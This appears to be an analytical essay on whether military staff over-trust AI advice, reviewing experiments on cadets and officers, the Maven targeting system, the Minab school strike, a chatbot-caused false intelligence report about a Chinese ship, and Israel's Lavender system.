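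The odds of using the software were twice as high in the scenario with the late change of orders (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Yet several participants said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it from the start because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The experimenters had the impression that these participants struggled most with the change.

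The participant with the best score in the rushed scenario accepted the software's plan as good enough, then used his remaining seconds to improve it by reassigning a pair of missiles. This was safe because the software never broke the basic requirements. With a tool like Donovan, whose plan ignored resource limits, he would have needed those seconds to check the plan.

A possible explanation for the two reactions is that advice takes time both to use and to check. Using it means asking for it, reading it and turning it into action. Time pressure discourages whichever of the two is slow. People under pressure will therefore accept a plan unchecked if it is quick to use but slow to check, and ignore it if it is slow to use.

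The same rise in time pressure can lead a staff to defer to an AI's finished plan and neglect an AI's suggestion for improving the staff's own plan. With the earlier numbers, if each minute is worth 2 points, the staff should do the ten-minute check, because it takes 20 points' worth of time and prevents an expected loss of 24. It should also spend five minutes reading and entering a suggestion that would improve its own plan by 12 points, because that time is worth only 10. If each minute is worth 3 points, the check takes 30 points' worth of time and the suggestion takes 15, so neither is worthwhile.

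| Situation under time pressure | Reaction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer comes first and checking it is slow | More deference | Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment |
| The AI's answer comes first but its errors are obvious | Little change | *Split-Second Decisions* |
| The user must read suggestions and carry them out | Neglect | Price and colleagues |
| Software offers a whole plan on request | More use, but some people forget to ask | Boussemart and colleagues |

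The explanation was fitted to these results afterward, and none of the experiments varied both costs. But some other research supports it. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When they had less time to revise it, they usually relied on the AI less. Keeping an answer takes no time, whether it came from the person or the AI, so people under pressure may stay with the one they already have.

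*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) likewise cites research showing that people take less advice from algorithms when the advice is harder to process. It proposes that people who consider themselves experts have the extra burden of repeatedly deciding whether to trust the AI over their own judgement. If so, an experienced planner under pressure may be more likely to ignore a tool, while an officer working outside his field accepts its answer.

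Inexperience doesn't always lead to deference, though. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, participants had 20 seconds to respond to each of 54 directives about engaging targets, and had been warned that the directives might be wrong. The less experienced users ignored every directive and engaged as they saw fit. Everyone had the same amount of time, so time pressure alone can't explain why they did this. Deciding for themselves may have seemed easier than working out which directives to believe.

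For planning staffs, the form of the AI's output may therefore matter as much as the deadline. A tool that delivers a complete order, ready for signature, encourages planners to defer to it because signing is much faster than checking. A chat window beside the map is easier to neglect because planners have to stop, type a question, read the answer and redraw the plan. Price and colleagues recommend a better interface and closer links to the simulation, which would probably make their assistant less distracting. But if these changes made suggestions quicker to accept and no quicker to check, planners who had neglected the assistant could start deferring to it.

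## Do military personnel over-trust AI when it is measured?

The experiments so far suggest that military personnel mostly do not over-trust AI. West Point cadets seldom followed an AI's wrong advice, Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people, and Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored an AI's labels. But none of these experiments asked anyone to judge a plan, and each measured trust in a different way. For example, a cadet who gives up a right answer because an AI disagrees has made an error of commission, while an officer who approves fewer strikes when software proposes them may be prejudiced against the software or may have good reason to doubt it.

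### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues predicted that officers might rely on software either more than civilians do, because they expect to fight at high speed, or less, because their training teaches them what such tools get wrong. In May 2025 the researchers emailed 529 West Point cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, offered them a small amount of course credit, and received 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

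Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones with a time limit. After most answers, they received advice from an adviser and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
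|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Refused right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The modelled rates are about twice the raw ones because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total. In those rounds, the military participants made 20 errors in 258 (7.8%) and the civilians made 143 in 796 (18.0%). The model's figures differ slightly because it also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

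Even the modelled rates probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because in some rounds with wrong advice the participant had already made the same mistake. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and they switched to the wrong answer in 20 of those cases, or 10%. The same estimate for the civilians, who got 52% right in practice, is about 35%.

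The civilians' practice score of 52% is a problem for the comparison. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, and the practice rounds had no time limit, so many of the civilians evidently couldn't do the task. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The civilians may therefore have followed more bad advice because they were worse at recognising aircraft, not because they trusted AI too much. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

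Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference between cadets and civilians, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. But the cadets also answered three years later than the civilians, came from one country instead of nine, and had been admitted to a selective academy. Testing the effect of training would require a comparison with cadets who had not yet had it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence. In the article, Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, says the cadets' training is "probably not representative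 of the average military right now".

### Were the cadets averse to AI?

The cadets switched in 6.5% of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. The few errors they made may therefore have had little to do with automation, since some people give way when anyone contradicts them.

The cadets were influenced by how well tested an adviser was said to be. The experiment described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still undergoing it. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew. But the advisers described as extensively tested were right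 no more often than the others. A staff that relies on a tool's reputation for testing could be misled in the same way if the tool was tested badly or on a different kind of mission.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But their count of refusals seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, so it can't support that conclusion. If every round they counted were a real refusal, cadets would have rejected correct advice in nearly nine rounds out of ten (229 of about 258). Including those rounds would also explain why the cadets and civilians had almost the same results.

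Refusing the advice also did no harm on average. The advice was right half the time on a question with two answers, which is no better than a coin toss, so a cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft alone would have lowered his score by always following it. The cadets had no way of knowing how poor the advice was, so their refusals may still be evidence of their attitudes, but they are not evidence that those attitudes would make them worse at the job.

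### The nine-country survey

The civilians came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They wanted to know how people's knowledge of AI and their familiarity and experience with it affect how much they rely on it.

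In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

A switch can be a mistake or a correction, though, so the curve alone doesn't show that the people in the middle were biased. An expert who switches less might be rejecting bad advice or good advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, around half of the switches by those with little background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with more. Knowing about AI seems to have helped these people judge when to take the AI's advice.

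If soldiers follow the same curve, officers whose army has just issued them AI tools may defer to the tools more as they gain a little experience, and less later. This is a guess, because the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. Its participants were also members of the public, who on average got only 53% of the practice rounds right.

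The survey also found that people switched more often for an AI than for a human analyst when the adviser was still in training, but more often for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. People may assume that a program still in training is at least competent, while an analyst still in training is a beginner. Soldiers trying out a research platform such as COA-GPT are in roughly the first situation, where the public switched more often for the AI.

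### Israeli personnel judge strikes

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler recreated the interface and functions of a real AI system for selecting targets. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that participants then assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts about possible targets.

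In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

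He also uses the result to criticize other legal scholars, many of whom, he argues, assume that people will rubber-stamp an AI's targets and repeat this so often that an untested assumption is becoming conventional wisdom. He has a point here, because a test of two thousand military personnel using a close copy of a real system is far better evidence than an assumption, and better than one remark in a wargame.

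The experiment rules out a preference for AI but not careless approval, because it compared two sources of intelligence without testing whether participants approved the right strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approve 70% of strikes when officers supply the intelligence and 60% when software does, but only 40% of the strikes are justified. They would trust AI less than officers and still approve far too many of its targets.

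Whether "aversion" to the software is an error also depends on how good its intelligence is. Trusting it less than the officers is a mistake if its intelligence is as good as theirs, but good judgement if participants have reason to think it is worse. In that case, it is even better judgement to demand more of the software when many civilians could die. Closing the gap would not necessarily improve decisions, since people could end up approving bad strikes equally often from both sources. However, the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, says that the added explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, which is a stronger claim than equal approval.

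The setting may matter as much as the interface. Targeting staff in Gaza reportedly had a queue of other targets waiting and superiors counting how many they produced. Participants in an experiment face neither pressure, and they know that researchers will study their answers, which could make them more careful. The same person might therefore approve an AI's target at work that he would question in an experiment.

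### Australian trainees watch labelled video

Participants in *Black Box Warfare* reacted to the AI, but those in an Australian experiment may not have. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched twelve video clips of about twenty seconds each. In each clip a stranger appeared, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. The rule was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

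In one series of clips, a stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and in the other, either a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect on-screen labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and others had no labels. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly.

The published coefficients suggest that trainees in the first series, which had sharper footage, did need help. They imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, which means they shot roughly seven in ten of the people carrying cameras. An accurate label could have prevented many of those mistakes, but apparently it didn't. In the second series, trainees were right about 95% of the time, so the labels could have caused many more mistakes than they could have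 prevented.

Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to disregard the labels from the start. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. It was also so small that it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between accurate and inaccurate labels.

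Another reason not to apply this result to planning is that the Australian trainees never received a recommendation. A label identifies an object and leaves the gunner to decide what to do, whereas a recommended course of action already contains a decision. In the older sensor-to-shooter experiment, when the software was more reliable, a wrong recommendation did more harm than wrongly organised information.

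### Military trainees who did take advice

Some military samples have been swayed by advice. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers made more wrong decisions when the AI recommended the wrong choice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that the moral judgements of 62 US military cadets also shifted with advice. The cadets had spent three months of a course working with an adviser in simulated command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

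The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an invented war. After they had answered, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the robot adviser was about as persuasive as the human one (49% against 48%). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

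Since the dilemma has no agreed right answer, this isn't automation bias. Some cadets may also have changed their minds on their own, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no group that answered twice without advice. But people who reverse themselves within minutes on the same adviser's word seem to have had little basis for their answers. A cadet who disagrees with the AI about an aircraft can point to its wing tips, but has nothing similar to point to for a judgement about acceptable losses, and planning involves many such judgements.

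### Do the wargames contradict the experiments?

The anecdotes and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. The evidence from the Army War College game is one player's remark, "The machine said it was okay." If ten officers saw the same wrong advice, and each independently had the cadets' 8.3% chance of following it, the chance that at least one would follow it is 58%. With sixteen officers, it is 75%. An observer should therefore expect to hear somebody side with the machine quite often, even in a group as careful as the cadets. The staff college officers who kept overriding their AI also behaved much as one would expect from the experiments.

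A low individual rate doesn't explain why the War College team built on a flawed plan and then delayed changing it. Several differences between the game and the experiments might explain it.

| In the planning game | Has anyone tested whether this increases deference? |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer came before the team had its own | Yes, but on members of the public solving puzzles |
| The plan took time to check | Partly, in the aircraft task |
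| People decided as a team | Yes, but only with crews of two |
| The decision did not look lethal | Partly, by comparing strikes with each other |
| The team had already built on the plan | No, not in any of these military experiments |

The most direct evidence is about whether people see the AI's advice before or after they answer. In the game about treating aliens, people who saw the advice first were more likely to match it when it was bad, mainly when they were in a hurry. The design of the West Point experiment probably made over-trust less likely, because every cadet committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Nobody has varied the order with a military staff and a real plan.

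Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't help much if people can't go back to the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it was. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

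That is several times the cadets' rate, although both groups had answered before getting advice. The missing evidence is an obvious explanation, but there are others. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were not officers in training, and their adviser was a talking humanoid that gestured and made faces. The participants were also unsure of their first answers. Those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who gave way had rated theirs at 49. A planner who receives an AI's plan before forming his own view is likely to be closer to those who gave way.

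The nine-country survey is a weak test of whether difficulty in checking advice matters. People switched their answers more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. But the harder rounds also came later and allowed less time, and the figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The Australian result points the other way, since the labels had no significant effect even when blurred footage made it harder for trainees to rely on their own eyes.

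Kahn and colleagues' study included five harder rounds in which cadets couldn't check the advice. The published bias rate leaves these rounds out, but they would be a better test of what a planning staff will do. If cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time when they could check it and 30% when they couldn't, their low rate would be weak evidence of how they would treat a twenty-task plan. If the two rates were close, there would be much less reason to worry about deference in planning.

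Even so, difficulty in checking can only partly explain what happened at the War College, because the players there found the flaw themselves.

Teamwork is a less promising explanation. *Check the box!* summarises a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. If that holds for larger groups, testing people one at a time should give roughly the right answer. It may not hold, because a staff has ranks, specialities and a commander whose opinion counts most. A junior logistics officer who spots a shortage has to persuade others, which no cadet in the aircraft task had to do.

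The stakes may matter more. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on AI when a strike threatened many civilians. A movement table or a fuel estimate does not seem to threaten anyone, even though a column that runs out of fuel within range of enemy artillery can lose more people than a bad strike kills. An officer could therefore distrust software when it proposes a target but accept its march schedule without checking it. If so, experiments about shooting and bombing will underestimate how much officers defer to AI in planning. Researchers could test this by giving the same officers a strike plan and a supply plan from the same tool, with an error of similar size in each.

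The last difference fits the War College game best, but these experiments do not test it, because they end when the participant accepts or rejects the advice. In the game, the remark about the machine came after the team had accepted the plan, worked on it for half an hour and discovered the flaw. Changing course then meant throwing away work and admitting a mistake in front of colleagues, while a cadet who changes "friendly" to "hostile" loses nothing by it.

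Organisers could also measure this with a wargame in which they plant a flaw in the plan and tell some teams that an AI wrote it and others that an officer did. They would point out the flaw to some teams after five minutes and to others after thirty. If the teams told at thirty minutes then took longer to abandon the plan, whoever they thought had written it, the work already done would explain the delay better than trust in AI would. If they took longer only when they thought an AI had written it, the player at the War College probably meant what he or she said.

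## What does an unchecked plan do to the kill chain?

A wargame team that finds a flaw in its plan late loses time and perhaps the game. In a war, other people are already acting on the plan by then. Drone crews are searching the areas listed in it, and gunners have loaded the weapons it calls for. They are working through the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces usually divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

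### What the plan settles before the search begins

For example, a brigade might plan to cross a river at 6 a.m. and expect enemy artillery to be the main threat to its bridge. Its staff would then put the enemy's guns at the top of the target list, assign guided rockets to hit them and schedule the strikes for twenty minutes before the crossing. The staff would also limit how much risk to civilians a duty officer may accept without asking the commander.

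| Step | What people do | What the plan has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search for signs of the enemy | Where to look, and which targets matter most |
| Fix | Establish what the object is and exactly where | How sure they must be |
| Track | Keep it in view | How long a drone may stay on one target |
| Target | Choose a weapon, check the rules, get approval | Which weapon suits which target, and who may accept what risk |
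| Engage | Strike | When the strike must land |
| Assess | Look at the damage and decide whether to strike again | What counts as success |

Making these decisions early saves time. When a drone crew finds a gun, nobody has to debate whether it matters or what to fire at it. But a mistake in the plan then affects every target. If the plan prioritizes guns when the main danger is a minefield on the far bank, the drone crews will spend the night looking for guns instead of mines. If the staff chose rockets for guns in open fields, the crew that finds one beside a clinic has the wrong weapon ready. The planned timing also sets the last moment when an objection can stop a strike. Some weapons act without further approval, so no officer reviews their strikes. Even an officer who applies the limit on civilian risk correctly can approve a bad strike, because the limit came from a draft that nobody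 questioned.

### How a guess turns into a target

People at each step answer a different question. One officer works out where the object is, another works out what would destroy it, and the pilot checks whether the coordinates match the order. The people at the first two steps mostly decide whether the object is a military target. A lawyer may review that decision later, but will often have to rely on the same file.

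Doubts also get lost between steps. The South Korean planning software described earlier marks a guessed artillery position with a dashed line. But a rocket crew needs a coordinate, and a guessed coordinate looks exactly like an observed one. An officer who receives a grid reference labelled "artillery, priority one" will naturally assume that somebody saw artillery there.

In Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, says that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources or never asked about it. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

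Trusting the previous step is usually sensible. A pilot can't redo the intelligence work from the cockpit, and if everyone rechecked everything, most moving targets would be gone before anyone fired. But an error missed in the early steps may go unnoticed even in the last one, assessment. If assessors check only whether the strike destroyed what it was aimed at, they will count the destruction of a wrongly chosen building as a success.

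### What three reviews are worth

Suppose three people review every plan, and each independently catches 70% of the bad ones. Then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of bad plans get through. Now suppose the second and third reviewers see the first one's signature, look less closely, and each catch only 20% of the bad plans that reach them. Then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 19.2% get through, about seven times as many.

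If 50 targets in a list of 1,000 are bad, about one survives three independent reviews, but about ten survive if the reviewers after the first are trusting. The commander can't tell which kind of review a plan had, because both produce three signatures. Adding signatures is a poor remedy, since it would take eleven trusting reviewers after the first to catch as many bad targets as two independent ones.

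Reviewers can also miss the same flaws without trusting one another. Suppose each reviewer catches 95% of glaring flaws and 45% of well-hidden ones, and half of all flaws are of each kind. The average is still 70%, but three independent reviews now let 8.3% of bad plans through, nearly all of them with hidden flaws. If all three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date photograph, they may all miss the same flaw. So a bad strike that passed three reviews doesn't by itself prove that any reviewer deferred to another.

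Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon's core targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a program that brings together satellite images, radar and human intelligence, and lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, help rank them, and help with details from fuel to munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. People still approve the strikes, but Maven covers much of the kill chain before the strike and helps with the priorities and weapons that a plan would otherwise settle.

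Maven greatly reduces the labour needed for targeting, but it can leave a small cell little time to review each target when the list is long. Kahn and colleagues cite the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about twenty people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. If twenty people working twelve-hour shifts had to review 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend about 14 minutes of work on each, whereas 2,000 people on the same shifts could spend 24 hours. This calculation is illustrative and does not describe the war on Iran, for which the United States had compiled many targets long in advance.

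More and more of the work runs through Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Merging systems closes the gaps in which a warning can get lost, but it also makes two systems less likely to disagree, and a disagreement often prompts someone to look again.

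On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in those 24 hours. Accounts of Claude's part conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. This difference may be small, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. The important question is then how closely the officer checked it, which neither account addresses.

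### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime (Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). It found no evidence that the school had any military use. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States had still not published that inquiry in late October.

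Satellite images also show that the school had not been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base for years. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017, according to the Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A reviewer could have found the mistake by comparing the target file with a newer image, so bias may explain the failure to look.

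Most of what is known about how the school stayed on the target list comes from unnamed officials. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times but never updated the entry. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that Central Command then relied on coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. If these accounts are right, the repeated reviews may have made the entry look more reliable than it was.

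The UN mission adds that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. This finding is compatible with the account of the old database. The commander's supposed presence would explain why US forces wanted to strike, and the old entry would explain why they expected a military building.

The role of AI is in dispute. In March, US officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the analysts who compiled the target lists. They said reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new images with old ones.

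Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates the findings, in which AI was one cause among several. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, summarized what appears to be the same investigation in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). In that account, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*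 (2026).

In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the officials were not trusting the machine too much, because they overrode its warnings to save time. Staff would have made an error of omission if they had relied on Maven for a warning that never came, but the UN mission's verdict that the United States acted recklessly, and not just negligently, also fits an ignored warning better than a missing one.

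Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while the staff worked in another. The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. If most entries on a long list were old, an alert that this one was old gave nobody a reason to start with it.

Haste could explain much of the failure to check targets, even without any bias towards AI. During the US campaign in Yemen in 2025, the number of strikes in a short time stretched the military's capacity to vet targets, according to The Intercept (2025). US doctrine also makes target vetting, a check of the underlying intelligence, optional. It is unclear whether Central Command did it before the Iran strikes, according to The Decoder.

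Minab is therefore good evidence that an unverified record can pass through a whole kill chain, but much weaker evidence that people trusted it because of AI. The witnesses also have a stake in the explanation, since officers under investigation benefit if some of the blame falls on software, and Palantir benefits if it doesn't. Petraeus, the retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but that wouldn't rule out automation bias, which is a mistake made by the people who decide. It would help to know whether reviewers opened current imagery less often for sites Maven recommended than for sites that came from a person.

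Keating notes that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This should catch some stale records, but it also gives staff a better reason to leave that check to Maven, so the cases it misses could matter more.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept and board it. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). Military aircraft were already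 in the air when officials discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believes the episode "almost started a war".

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources, and the US military had not responded to it when China's state-run Global Times (环球时报) covered it the next day in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026). Keating points out that CNN's report leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how the error was discovered. According to the Global Times, officials found the error when they rechecked the intelligence just before the operation.

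This mistake came at the start of the chain, and the next steps could not have revealed it. An aircraft crew could locate the ship and follow it for days without learning anything about what was in the hold. If the boarding had gone ahead, the report would not have been properly tested until armed Americans opened containers on a Chinese ship.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which may be right about the analyst. If the analyst had the shipping documents and copied the chatbot's conclusion without reading them, that was an error of commission. But an analyst who had no way to check the claim made a different mistake by passing it on without saying it was unchecked.

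The label "automation bias" fits the people who planned the boarding less well. They apparently learned that a chatbot had been used for the report only when somebody rechecked it, so until then they were trusting a colleague. Training them to doubt AI would not have helped, because they had no indication that AI was involved. A note on how the analyst had reached the conclusion might have helped.

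The ship and the school also needed different checks. The information about Minab had once been true, and its date would have shown that it was out of date. The report about the ship was new, so checking its date would not have caught the problem. Somebody had to ask where the claim came from, and somebody apparently did, though very late.

Global Times also relays an objection from social media users, who think the military is blaming AI for its analysts' faults. They point out that bad intelligence led the United States to invade Iraq and bomb a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory long before chatbots existed. The objection is partly fair, but a chatbot can write a convincing report on any ship in minutes, so a careless analyst can now produce many more such reports.

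### Lavender

Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza to recommend suspected militants as targets, raises similar questions. Keating cites +972 Magazine's reporting that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. They also approved strikes within seconds, according to early reports.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong. Relying on a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted, in other words Israel's rules of engagement. They make this argument in a footnote and do not examine the evidence on either side.

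Software scores how likely each person is to be a militant, and commanders set the cut-off score. In a made-up example, a strict cut-off produces a list of 1,000 people, 30 of whom are not militants. A looser one adds another 1,000, 170 of whom are not, which raises the error rate from 3% to 10%. The commander who loosened the cut-off accepted 170 more mistakes in return for 830 more militants. An officer who then approves the list is following a rule about acceptable risk set before the kill chain began, and he may be well aware that the software makes mistakes.

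The complaint about rubber-stamping still matters because reviewers determine how many of the mistakes let through by the cut-off stay on the list. If they catch 70% of the 200 mistakes, 60 people remain on the list wrongly. If they have a few seconds per name and catch 5%, 190 do. Commanders may have set the review time as well as the cut-off, in which case the officers' speed was also a matter of policy.

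Evidence of automation bias would have to come from individual files. It would be a case in which an officer had time to read a file containing good reason to think that a man was not a militant, but approved the strike anyway because Lavender had picked him. Neither side reports such cases. The experiments on Israeli personnel are some evidence against a general habit of deference, but they did not recreate the pressure of a real operation.

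Shereshevsky also worries that such systems could increase destruction even if every target were lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. A plan to strike every lawful target of a certain kind would permit far more destruction with the AI system than with the traditional process, which would run out of targets fairly soon. Shereshevsky says this is a theoretical argument and not something he has measured.

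### When delay kills

Slow approval can also harm people. If a rocket launcher drives away while a staff is still checking the target, its crew may fire on a town the next morning.

Suppose software reports 100 mobile launchers, but five are civilian lorries carrying four people each. A ten-minute check that catches 70% of the mistakes would save 14 people on average. But if a tenth of the 95 real launchers escape during the check and each later kills two people, the delay leads to 19 deaths. Striking at once would be better on these numbers. If the five vehicles were buses with 40 passengers each, the check would save 140 people and the delay would still lead to 19 deaths, so skipping the check would be indefensible.

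Commanders don't have complete legal discretion over this calculation. An article in Just Security about Minab argues that a factually wrong classification cannot satisfy the requirement of military necessity, however confident people were in it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says the failure to take precautions there was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny at least accepting the risk.

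Speed was also a poor excuse at Minab because a building doesn't move. Surprise may have required US forces to hit many targets at once on the first day, but the site had probably been on their list for years, and they could have checked it a month earlier without letting anything escape. The argument for speed is much stronger for moving targets, which are also the ones the US military mostly uses AI for, according to Albergotti.

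He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab because it can take in far more information than the people who missed the school. A simple internet search might have been enough, since a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would help more than having another officer read the same database entry. If two trusting reviewers let 19.2% of bad plans through, an independent cross-check that catches 70% of those would reduce the share to 5.8%.

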